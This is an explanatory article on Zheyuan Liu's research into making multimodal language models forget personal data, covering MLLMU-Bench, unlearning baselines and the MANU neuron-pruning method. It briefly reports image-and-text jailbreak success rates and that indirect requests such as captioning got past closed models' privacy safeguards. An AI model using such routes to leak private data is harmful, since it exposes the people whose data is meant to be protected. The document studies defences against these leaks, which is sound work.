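# Zheyuan Liu's work on unlearning in multimodal large language models

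## Background: removing knowledge from models that read images and text

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training, without retraining it from scratch. The usual reason is privacy. Large models memorise parts of their training data, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand deletion of their data. What a neural network learned about one person can't be deleted like a row in a database, because it is stored in weights that the network also uses for everything else. Retraining without that person's data is the only sure remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request.

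A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it can answer questions about pictures as well as text. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) includes an invented profile of Lena Forsberg, a Stockholm-born environmental scientist who lives in Oslo, earns €62,000 a year and has a cat named Saffron. A model trained on this profile can give her salary to someone who types her name or uploads her photograph, so deletion has to work for both kinds of query.

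Zheyuan (Frank) Liu, that paper's first author, is a doctoral researcher at the University of Notre Dame, where he started under Meng Jiang in August 2023, according to his homepage. His earlier work includes ConMU, which adjusts the balance between privacy, utility and computational efficiency; SKU, which removes harmful knowledge from language models; and SSU, led by Guangyao Dou, which removes copyrighted text in response to successive requests. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) surveys unlearning across language, image and multimodal models. The homepage is partly out of date, so his later work is easier to follow in the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics papers. Its page *Zheyuan Liu* lists two first-author papers from 2026 on the safety of dialogue and of agents. MTMCS-Bench tests whether models detect a harmful intention that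 builds up over several turns, and ReflecTool-Bench tests whether they detect their own mistakes in using tools. The page also lists a 2017 paper on a word game, which is almost certainly by one of several other researchers who share his name, since Liu began his undergraduate degree in 2019.

### What counts as forgetting

The training data $D$ includes a forget set $D_f$, which holds the profiles to remove, and a retain set $D_r$, which holds the profiles the model should still know. Fine-tuning on all of $D$ gives the vanilla model. Fine-tuning on $D_r$ alone gives the retain-only model, which shows what perfect forgetting would look like. Unlearning starts from the vanilla model and aims to produce a model indistinguishable from the retain-only one.

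"Could not tell apart" has a precise approximate version. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey that Liu co-wrote, state it in a form equivalent to

$$p_{\mathrm{retrain}}(R) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, p_{\mathrm{unlearn}}(R) + \delta,$$

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Here $R$ is any outcome one cares to name, such as "the model answers Oslo when someone asks where Lena lives". The left side is the chance of that outcome after training on $D_r$ alone, and $p_{\mathrm{unlearn}}(R)$ is its chance after training on all of $D$ and then unlearning $D_f$. The probabilities run over the randomness in training and unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other, apart from a small allowance $\delta$.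 Setting both numbers to zero demands an exact match.

Nobody certifies that a large language model meets this ideal. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that one family of methods with provable guarantees must compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, that matrix has roughly $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore ask the unlearned model questions and look at its answers. Invented people such as Lena do not appear in the base model's training data, so producing a retain-only model takes only one more short fine-tuning run on the other profiles, with no new pretraining.

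Liu's 2024 survey sets a different target for generative models. It defines the forget set by the unwanted answers, which the model should never give, whatever the prompt. The survey uses three measures of unlearning. Accuracy is the share of targeted outputs that the model no longer gives, generalizability is the same share for related outputs outside the training data, and locality is the share of retained questions on which the answer is unchanged. A model can meet this target and still differ from one trained only on the retained data. A model never trained on facts about Lena will still pick Oslo some of the time on a multiple-choice question, so a model that never picks it would be avoiding the right answer, which is a trace of having learned it.

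### How a picture reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5 is one of the two models in Zheyuan Liu's unlearning experiments. Haotian Liu and colleagues built it and describe its design in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its image encoder, CLIP, takes a 336-by-336-pixel picture and outputs 576 vectors, one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid (*Imp*, 2024). A small two-layer network called the connector converts each vector to the size of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the language model. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates its answer token by token. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

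The developers first trained the connector alone, then trained the connector and the language model together. They left the image encoder fixed throughout. The model does not use the encoder or connector to answer a text-only question, so anything it can say about Lena in response must come from the language model's weights.

Each layer of the language model has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Leaving out constants, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard MLP as

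$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

A neuron is one term $i$ of this sum. It compares the incoming vector $x$ with its key $k_i$, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to get its activation, and adds its value $v_i$, scaled by that activation, to the output. Neuron pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero, so it no longer adds anything to the output.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a neuron's key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words likely to follow. Experiments on single facts gave this idea some support. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) found that damping or amplifying neurons tied to particular facts changed how strongly the model expressed those facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which measures how much each internal activation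 matters to a given answer. Their results pointed to MLP modules in the middle layers, according to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reported similar evidence for multimodal models. Switching off the neurons it selected suppressed the target knowledge more than switching off those selected by an earlier method, but also disturbed other knowledge more. Liu, Dou and colleagues cite work of this kind as their reason for pruning MLP neurons in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

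However, finding where a fact is active does not determine where to change the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, and that edits often succeed at layers where the fact does not seem to be located. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied a newer type of language model, found that tracing and editing success were strongly correlated across the layers of one model (0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33).

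### One fact, two routes

The vanilla model can answer a text question about where Lena Forsberg lives. According to the best-supported account, early MLP layers process the tokens of her name and add associated facts at those positions. Middle and late layers then carry the relevant fact to the end of the question, where the model produces "Oslo".

When the model is shown her photograph and asked where this person lives, the 576 visual vectors do not match the embeddings of any words, so the model must form a representation of who she is before it can retrieve the fact. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) calls these two steps identification and extraction. If the identity becomes clear only in the middle layers, the early layers that would have supplied the facts have already run.

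Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. They asked 14 models about things shown in pictures, excluded cases where the model misidentified the picture, and compared the remaining answers with those of a text-only model given the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19 percent correctly, against 30 percent for Llama-2-7B-chat, a close relative of its language model. In three LLaVA-type models, they then took the early MLP outputs that the name produces in the text-only model and copied them into the run with the picture. This corrected 35 percent of the failures on average, compared with 16 percent when the outputs were copied to random positions. The missing early step therefore accounts for only part of the gap. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) also found a gap, with an average fall in performance of about 59 percent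 across seven models.

The layer-by-layer account is less certain. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) locates the information for visual questions in LLaVA's early layers, including the first four MLPs, whereas Venhoff and colleagues found no active early site there when the input was a picture. The two teams used different questions and tracing methods. The pattern also depends on the model. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both newer than LLaVA-1.5, seem to use similar layers for names and pictures, and they lose little or no accuracy when a picture replaces the name.

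None of these experiments involved people like Lena, who appear only in a model's fine-tuning data. Her training examples pair her face directly with questions and answers, so the model may have learned to link her face to "Oslo" without using her name. In either case, if image and text inputs reach the fact through partly different neurons, training the model to forget it under one kind of input can leave it intact under the other. Liu calls this imbalanced unlearning.

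### The standard methods and their costs

Liu's two papers use the same five baselines, four of which are training methods taken from text-only language models. All four start from the loss that ordinary training lowers, $L(D, w)$, which is the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the correct answers in a dataset $D$.

**Gradient ascent** raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

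$$-L(D_f, w).$$

Each step makes "Oslo" a less likely answer to the question about Lena's home. The formula does not protect other knowledge, and it has no stopping point because the loss grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's utility, meaning what it can still do after unlearning, drops quickly and its answers turn to gibberish. They tested the method on TOFU, a text-only benchmark of 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the data, forgetting was best after six gradient steps and then got drastically worse, so a usable result depends on stopping at the right moment.

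**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$-L(D_f, w) + L(D_r, w).$$

This needs access to the retained data, and it protects only what that data covers. The forget term is as unbounded as before.

**KL minimization** replaces the second term with a comparison between the original model $M_o$ and the current one $M_c$:

$$-L(D_f, w) + \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{s \in D_r} \mathrm{KL}(M_o \,\|\, M_c)(s).$$

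The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Keeping it small during unlearning holds the model close to its original answers, including the mistakes, and requires a copy of the original model for comparison. Liu and colleagues saw weaker forgetting with this method, but not clearly the better retention one would expect in exchange. After LLaVA had unlearned 5 percent of the profiles, its multiple-choice accuracy on the retained ones was 38.83 percent, compared with 39.09 percent after gradient ascent and 46.11 percent before unlearning.

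**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected ones:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ for question $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the ratio of the two. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent times a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. This weight is 1 when both models give the answer the same probability, and it shrinks as the current model forgets the answer. At $\beta = 0.9$, the value in Liu's experiments,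 the weight falls to about 0.03 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting values only logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent. In Liu's tests, NPO usually removed less of the targeted knowledge than the two gradient methods did and preserved more of the rest.

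Liu's version differs from the original in its reference model and its lack of a retain loss. Zhang and colleagues use the model before unlearning as the reference, and got their best results by adding the retain loss $L(D_r, w)$. The formula in Liu's papers has no retain term, and Liu and colleagues state that they fine-tuned the reference on the retain set only, though the same paragraph also describes it as trained on the entire dataset. With a retain-only reference, unlearning slows at a sensible point, once the model gives "Oslo" a lower probability than a model never trained on Lena would. But anyone who already has a retain-only model can use it directly and doesn't need unlearning.

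The fifth baseline is a **system prompt**, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's question, which tells the model "please do not generate any personal-related information". This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still there for anyone who can remove the instruction. A model that obeyed would also refuse questions about everyone, including the people it should still know about as well as Lena. Liu and colleagues found that prompting preserved most retained knowledge and did little for forgetting, which suggests that the models largely ignored the instruction. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-4V and LLaVA with and without defensive prompts. Leakage remained a significant problem, and indirect requests such as captioning or rephrasing got past the safeguards of closed models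 more often.

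## The 2024 benchmark: does forgetting carry over between pictures and text?

Liu and colleagues built MLLMU-Bench to measure how well unlearning removes information about a person from a multimodal model. They also used it to test whether training on text alone makes a model forget what it can recall from a picture.

### Profiles, questions and scores

The benchmark contains profiles of 500 invented people. Their faces come from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website of computer-generated portraits. GPT-4o wrote a biography for each, with instructions to use unique names, birth years that fit the apparent ages, and a wide range of countries, jobs and incomes. Another 153 profiles describe real celebrities, with photographs from the public CelebA dataset. Human reviewers checked the pictures and answers.

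Half of the 20,754 questions come with a picture, and the other half are text only. The totals give 18 questions per image, ten of them multiple choice, although the paper's text lists 14 per person. The researchers made vanilla versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. They then randomly picked 5, 10 or 15 percent of the 500 people (25, 50 or 75) for the model to forget.

If Lena Forsberg is one of the 25 people to be forgotten, the Forget Set holds the questions about her and the other 24, with their original pictures. The Test Set covers the same people, but an image model called Arc2Face has redrawn their faces in new poses, and GPT-4o has reworded the questions or written new ones. A model that forgot only the exact training examples would still do well on the Test Set. The Retain Set covers the other invented people, such as Amelia Kuznetsov, a scientist in Copenhagen. The Real Celebrity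 Set is not used in unlearning, so a lower score on it means unlearning has damaged knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

Each set uses three tasks. In multiple choice, the model's answer to a question such as where Lena lives is the option it gives the highest probability. In the free-answer task, the model writes a reply, and ROUGE-L measures how many words it shares with the reference answer in the same order. If the reference were "Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo", the wrong reply "Lena Forsberg lives in Bergen" would still score 0.8 out of 1, so GPT-4o also grades factual accuracy from 1 to 10. In the third task, the model fills in a blank, such as the name of Lena's cat, and only an exact match with "Saffron" counts as correct. Liu and colleagues assume that a person's name is public and that the model should forget everything else in the profile. They leave removing a single attribute,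 such as an address, to future work.

On the Forget Set, lower scores count as better unlearning, whatever the model produces instead of the right answer. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model should forget that a man's pet is a turtle. After gradient ascent it answered "dogggggg", and they marked this as successful unlearning. A model trained only on the retained data would more likely make a fluent wrong guess. A low Forget Set score can therefore also mean that unlearning damaged the model generally, which can be checked by measuring how far its scores fell on people it was not meant to forget.

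### What the standard methods removed

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 25 people to forget. "Factuality" is GPT-4o's grade.

| Method | Forget: choice (%) | Forget: factuality | Forget: blanks (%) | Retain: choice (%) | Retain: factuality | Retain: blanks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 51.70 | 6.78 | 25.81 | 46.11 | 6.41 | 27.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.40 | 3.38 | 17.19 | 39.09 | 2.97 | 18.96 |
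| Gradient difference | 43.60 | 3.05 | 16.00 | 41.07 | 4.14 | 16.90 |
| KL minimization | 46.80 | 5.04 | 20.46 | 38.83 | 4.20 | 21.03 |
| System prompt | 46.80 | 4.51 | 23.81 | 42.99 | 5.42 | 26.75 |
| NPO | 45.61 | 3.41 | 22.76 | 42.61 | 4.38 | 21.37 |

Gradient ascent cut multiple-choice accuracy by 7.3 points on the Forget Set and by 7.0 on the Retain Set, which it should have left alone. The Retain Set lost slightly more in the other two tasks. Its factuality score fell by 3.44, against 3.40 for the Forget Set, and its fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell by 8.9 points, against 8.6. These numbers look much more like general damage than like the removal of 25 people. The model answered "1000000", for example, when asked about the favourite hobby of a woman in the Retain Set.

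NPO lowered multiple-choice scores by 6.1 points on the Forget Set and 3.5 points on the Retain Set, but fill-in-the-blank scores fell more on the Retain Set than on the Forget Set. The system prompt barely changed accuracy on celebrities, which went from 51.80 percent to 51.60 percent.

The system prompt also gives a rough gauge of noise, since it applies to everyone equally. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points on the Forget Set and 3.1 on the Retain Set, so a gap of 1.8 points can evidently arise without any targeting. The gaps for NPO (2.6 points) and gradient difference (3.1 points) were not much larger. With ten multiple-choice questions per image, 25 people give about 250 questions, so one point is two or three answers.

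In some cases, forgetting was more selective when the forget set was larger. With 75 people to forget, NPO lowered LLaVA's score by 6.4 points on the Forget Set and only 1.2 on the Retain Set, but with 50 people the drops were 1.8 and 1.9. Gradient ascent was more selective on Idefics2, where forgetting 75 people lowered the score by 16.8 points on the Forget Set and 8.2 on the Retain Set. Across the methods, Liu and colleagues found that stronger forgetting went with weaker performance on retained people, celebrities and general tests of reasoning and helpfulness.

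The table has no row for the retain-only model. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the one they used as NPO's reference, so we can't tell how far 44.40 percent is from complete forgetting. With four options, blind guessing gives 25 percent. Measured against that baseline, gradient ascent removed only about a quarter of the vanilla model's accuracy above chance. But a model never trained on Lena could do better than chance, because a surname like Forsberg suggests Scandinavia and a face suggests an approximate birth year. If the retain-only model scored 44 percent, gradient ascent would already have reached the target on this task.

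### Unlearning with pictures and without them

For the central experiment, Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on LLaVA twice, with the same 25 people to forget. One run used pictures together with the text about each person, and the other used the text alone. They then tested both models with multimodal and with text-only questions. The results appear as bar charts without figures, but the text of the paper is clear about which run removed more from the Forget and Test Sets:

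| Task | Tested with a picture | Tested with words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Image-plus-text training | Text-only training |
| Free answer | Text-only training | Text-only training |
| Fill in the blank | Text-only training | Text-only training |

Text-only training removed more in five of the six comparisons, including two of the three with pictures. This seems to conflict with the claim in the paper's introduction that unlearning text alone is insufficient because the model may keep what it learned from images. In the abstract of the April 2025 version, Liu and colleagues describe it as surprising that text-only methods did better on free answers, while multimodal methods did better on multiple choice with pictures.

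Text-only unlearning removes more, but Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that it also did worse than multimodal unlearning on retained people and celebrities, and that it collapsed faster even after careful tuning. They saw the same tendency with NPO and KL minimization. They suggest that text plays the central part in a multimodal model's decisions, so changes made through text have wider effects.

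That damage also changes how to read the five wins, because a model that has lost the ability to follow instructions will score low on free answers and blanks about anybody, with or without a picture. Multiple choice is less affected, since the model only has to rank the options. It is also the task in which each run removed more under its own kind of input, as one would expect if pictures and names reach a fact by partly separate routes. So the paper's best evidence for imbalanced unlearning is a single row of the table, the one for multiple choice. The same trend held for the other training methods and the larger forget sets on LLaVA.

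A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same Retain Set score and then compare what they had forgotten. Without that, we can't distinguish deeper forgetting from heavier damage in the text-only run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the gap only empirically and did not find its cause.

### Refusing a request and forgetting a fact

A few months earlier, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, they argued that text-only unlearning can be enough, because models like LLaVA convert every input into the language model's own space before answering. If the language model has learned to avoid harmful answers, it shouldn't matter whether the request came in words or in a picture.

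The researchers changed only the language model and left the image encoder and connector fixed. They combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, ordinary training towards replies such as "I cannot assist with this", and a KL term that kept answers to harmless questions close to the original ones. They then measured how often attacks still produced a harmful answer, using LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only unlearning cut the success rate of one set of image-and-text attacks from 75.7 to 7.5 percent, and of another from 37.5 to 1.8 percent. Multimodal unlearning left the two rates at 28.5 and 21.0 percent, and they estimate that it can take up to six times as much computation as text-only unlearning.

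The comparison is not quite even, because the multimodal run learned from a single dataset of harmful images called FigStep. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on FigStep left the first attack rate at 61.1 percent, while the same procedure on a more varied multimodal dataset brought it down to 7.9, about level with text-only unlearning. Some of the apparent weakness of multimodal training may therefore come from narrow data. When the work appeared at a conference that November, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the question in the title: *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*

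Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation for the success of text-only training. They found that in existing multimodal safety benchmarks, the text of the request often already reveals what is dangerous in the image. A model can then refuse based on the text alone, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles danger that is visible only in the picture.

Questions about Lena don't give this kind of help. "Where does the person in the image live?" contains neither her name nor anything else that sets her apart from Amelia, so the model has to identify her from the picture. Forgetting also requires a different change from refusing. A safety-trained model can give one stock refusal to a whole class of requests and keep all its knowledge. To forget Lena, a model must lose the link between her and a dozen details while keeping the same kind of link for 475 other people. Chakraborty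 and colleagues' result is good evidence that refusals learned from text can carry over to pictures. Their experiments did not test whether forgetting facts carries over too, and I would not expect their result to settle that.

Chunlin Liu, Junnian Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, did test facts. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could already recognise by both name and picture. For each fact, they wrote two versions of the question, identical except that one names the subject and the other shows a picture of it. They trained separate text-only and multimodal versions with four unlearning methods, and used different pictures for training and testing. Multimodal unlearning still worked on text-only questions, but text-only unlearning transferred poorly to questions with pictures.

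This result supports Zheyuan Liu's claim more strongly than his own experiment did. The models, from the Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision families, largely kept their general abilities, so a collapse in their writing was less likely to be mistaken for forgetting. That may be why text-only training looked so much weaker here than in the free-answer and fill-in-the-blank tasks of MLLMU-Bench. The two studies also used different models, and the knowledge came from pretraining in one and from a short fine-tuning run in the other.

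### CLIPErase: breaking the link between image and caption

Liu also co-authored *CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a preprint released that October, the same month as MLLMU-Bench. It studies CLIP, a simpler kind of model that has one encoder for images and one for text and learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Liu is not an author of the 2025 conference version, but its acknowledgements thank him for feedback on early drafts.

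The method minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{consistency}}.$$

The forget loss is the average dot product between the image and text vectors of each pair in the forget set, so lowering it pushes a picture of an apple away from the word "apple". The retain loss is CLIP's original training loss on the remaining pairs. The consistency loss is a KL divergence that penalises the new model for differing from the old one on those pairs.

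On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, Yang and colleagues used CLIPErase to reduce CLIP's accuracy on the forgotten class from 86.08 percent to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 72.85 to 90.99 percent, presumably because the retain loss gave CLIP extra practice on them. Gradient difference did almost as well, with zero and 89.96 percent, and the two methods were also close on image and caption retrieval. CLIPErase did much better than gradient difference on another model, BLIP, where gradient difference left 89.73 percent accuracy on the forgotten class. The edit also carried over to image generation. When Stable Diffusion used the altered text encoder, an object detector found apples in 2 percent of the pictures whose prompts mentioned them, down from 100 percent.

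CLIP matches pictures with captions and doesn't answer questions, so this experiment doesn't test forgetting facts such as a salary or home address. Yang and colleagues leave generative models such as LLaVA to future work. LLaVA doesn't use its CLIP encoder for text-only questions, so editing the encoder could at most stop the model from recognising Lena's face.

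## The 2025 method: pruning neurons chosen from both kinds of input

In February 2025, four months after the benchmark, Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Modality-Aware Neuron Unlearning (MANU), which involves no further training. It runs the vanilla model on questions with and without pictures, uses the activations to choose a small share of the MLP neurons, and sets their weights to zero. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in Vienna that July.

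### Different inputs, different neurons

In the 2025 paper, Zheyuan Liu and colleagues focus on one direction of imbalanced unlearning, in which knowledge is gone when a question includes a picture but remains when the question is only text. Chunlin Liu and colleagues later found that unlearning transferred weakly in the opposite direction, from text to pictures.

MANU is based on the hypothesis that the two kinds of input activate different neurons, so unlearning with picture questions would not change the neurons that connect Lena's name to her home.

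As evidence, Liu and colleagues present four heat maps of the language model's layers, one for each combination of question type (picture or text-only) and data set (forget or retain). Each map compares the vanilla model, a retrained model and the unlearning methods, with darker red meaning more retained knowledge. On the forget set, the earlier methods are pale for picture questions and darker for text-only ones. On the retain set, the vanilla and retrained models are darkest, while gradient ascent and gradient difference are noticeably lighter, which fits the general damage they did in the 2024 tests.

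The paper never defines what the colours measure, so it is unclear whether they track facts about Lena or something more general, such as how active a layer is. The maps also show whole layers, each containing thousands of neurons, so two inputs could produce different colours by activating the same neurons to different degrees. A direct test would list the most important neurons for each kind of input and count how many appear on both lists.

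Liu and colleagues also call the knowledge "entangled" across pictures and text, which seems to conflict with the idea of distinct neurons. Removing a fact under one input would also remove it under the other if both used the same neurons, whereas with no shared neurons nothing would be entangled and one could edit each group in turn. Both descriptions can be partly right if a face and a name activate separate neurons that lead to a common store of facts. Training on pictures might then break the link between Lena's face and her identity, while the model would still answer "Oslo" for anyone who types her name.

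*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for such a mixture. It gives examples of visual neurons that respond to parts of an image, text neurons that respond to words, and multimodal neurons that respond to both. However, a question asked with a picture also contains words, so this classification doesn't show which neurons retrieve a fact under each kind of input.

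### How MANU chooses the neurons

MANU first divides the forget set and the retain set into picture questions and text-only questions. It runs the vanilla model on all of them and records the activations of every MLP neuron in the language model and the image encoder. It then gives each neuron four scores on the forget set and the same four on the retain set.

Absolute importance compares the neuron's average activation, ignoring sign, on picture questions ($p$) and on text-only questions ($t$):

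$$I_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{|p - t|}{p + t + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.8 with the picture and 0.2 without it scores $0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6$. A neuron that averages 0.5 in both cases scores 0.

Frequency importance has the same form but uses counts. $N_{\mathrm{multi}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{text}}$ are the numbers of questions of each kind on which the activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

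$$I_{\mathrm{freq}} = \frac{|N_{\mathrm{multi}} - N_{\mathrm{text}}|}{N_{\mathrm{multi}} + N_{\mathrm{text}} + \epsilon}.$$

Liu and colleagues added it because most activations are close to zero, and a neuron that responds moderately but reliably to one kind of input may not stand out by its average activation. A neuron that passes the threshold on 90 picture questions and 30 text-only ones scores $60/120 = 0.5$.

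Variance importance measures how much the activation varies from question to question within each kind of input:

$$I_{\mathrm{var}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{multi}}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{text}}.$$

As printed, the square root covers only the first variance, though perhaps it was meant to cover the whole sum, so the formula adds a standard deviation to a variance. The reasoning behind this measure is that a neuron whose activation changes a lot carries more information than one that stays near zero.

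Root mean square importance compares the sums of the squared activations, which gives more weight to strong responses:

$$I_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{|Z^2_{\mathrm{multi}} - Z^2_{\mathrm{text}}|}{Z^2_{\mathrm{multi}} + Z^2_{\mathrm{text}} + \epsilon}}.$$

For equal numbers of questions and steady activations of 0.8 and 0.2, this comes to $\sqrt{0.60/0.68}$, or about 0.94.

MANU adds the four scores with equal weight to get a total $\mathcal{I}$ for each set of data, and then divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set:

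$$S_n = \frac{\mathcal{I}(D_f, n)}{\mathcal{I}(D_r, n) + \epsilon}.$$

MANU divides a neuron's total on the forget set by its total on the retain set to get a final score. A neuron with totals of 1.8 and 0.6 scores 3, while one with 1.8 on both scores 1, even if it responds much more strongly to pictures than to text. MANU ranks all neurons by this score and, in the main experiments, zeroes the top 2 percent. It scores each neuron separately, whereas *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits paths of connected neurons.

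### What the formulas reward

Three of the four measures compare the two kinds of input, so a neuron that responds equally to both scores zero on all three, and MANU can pick it only through variance. This is odd, because Liu and colleagues present MANU as a way to prune knowledge entangled across pictures and text, and a neuron shared by both routes to Lena's address is the one whose removal would block both.

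The variance measure can still find such a neuron. Suppose its activation is 1 on every question about Lena, with or without her picture, and 0 on questions about everyone else. With 25 people in the forget set and equally many questions about each, its variance is 0.0384 under both inputs, and its variance importance is about 0.23. On the retain set it scores zero on every measure, so the ratio is very large and MANU prunes it. But if the neuron also helps with questions about Amelia Kuznetsov and other retained people, and its total on the retain set is 0.6, the ratio drops to about 0.4, and it ranks below a neuron with the same total on both sets.

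Variance is also the only measure without an upper limit. It grows with the size of the activations, while each of the other three can't exceed 1. If a neuron switches between 0 and 1 equally often under both inputs, its variance importance is 0.75. If it switches between 0 and 10, its variance importance is 30, while the other three measures can add up to at most 3. Putting the root over the whole sum would reduce the 30 to about 7, still more than double that maximum.

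The image encoder raises a separate difficulty because LLaVA doesn't run it for text-only questions. If MANU records the missing activations as zero, every encoder neuron that responds at all to pictures scores about 1 on the three comparisons for both the forget set and the retain set, so only variance can separate the encoder neurons that matter for Lena from those that matter for Amelia.

Chance can also affect the ranking, because the forget set is much smaller than the retain set. Suppose a neuron passes the threshold on only four forget questions, three of them with pictures. Its frequency importance is 0.5, but it may have no real preference for pictures. If it has none, its score over the many retained questions would be close to zero, and the ratio would make it look specific to the people to be forgotten.

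Liu and colleagues tested the measures by leaving out one at a time, on LLaVA with 5 percent of the profiles to forget. These are the multiple-choice results:

| Version | Forget Set (%) | Retain Set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 51.70 | 46.11 |
| Full MANU | 41.25 | 43.38 |
| Without absolute importance | 40.33 | 42.37 |
| Without frequency importance | 47.35 | 45.12 |
| Without variance importance | 46.67 | 44.09 |
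| Without root mean square importance | 40.82 | 41.02 |

Leaving out either frequency or variance cut forgetting by about half. The frequency result suggests that variance does not outweigh the other scores, although nothing in the formulas prevents it. Leaving out either of the other two measures slightly increased forgetting but hurt performance on questions about retained people somewhat more than the full method did. Liu and colleagues take these results as support for weighting all four measures equally. The evidence for including absolute importance is weak, though, since removing it changed both multiple-choice scores by only about one point. Removing it had a larger effect on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained people, where accuracy fell from 24.08 to 19.22 percent.

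### Forgetting and collateral damage

MANU's clearest success was in making LLaVA forget 10 percent of the profiles. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 49.15 to 38.36 percent on the Forget Set, but only from 46.68 to 44.89 percent on the Retain Set. Accuracy on the Test Set, which has redrawn faces and reworded questions, fell by about as much as on the Forget Set, from 47.41 to 37.24 percent. The factuality grade that GPT-4o gave LLaVA's answers dropped from 6.40 to 3.48 for people the model should forget, but only from 5.44 to 5.35 for the others.

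The next table shows how many percentage points multiple-choice accuracy fell, first on the Forget Set and then on the Retain Set. All scores are averages over picture and text-only questions.

| Model and share to forget | MANU | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% | 10.5 / 2.7 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 8.1 / 5.0 | 6.1 / 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10% | 10.8 / 1.8 | 5.3 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 3.0 | 1.8 / 1.9 |
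| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15% | 9.8 / 1.2 | 10.9 / 7.6 | 8.4 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 1.2 |
| Idefics2-8B, 10% | 17.5 / 4.5 | 16.7 / 9.4 | 17.9 / 10.7 | 11.6 / 5.1 |
| Idefics2-8B, 15% | 18.2 / 2.9 | 16.8 / 8.2 | 19.3 / 10.8 | 13.2 / 3.6 |

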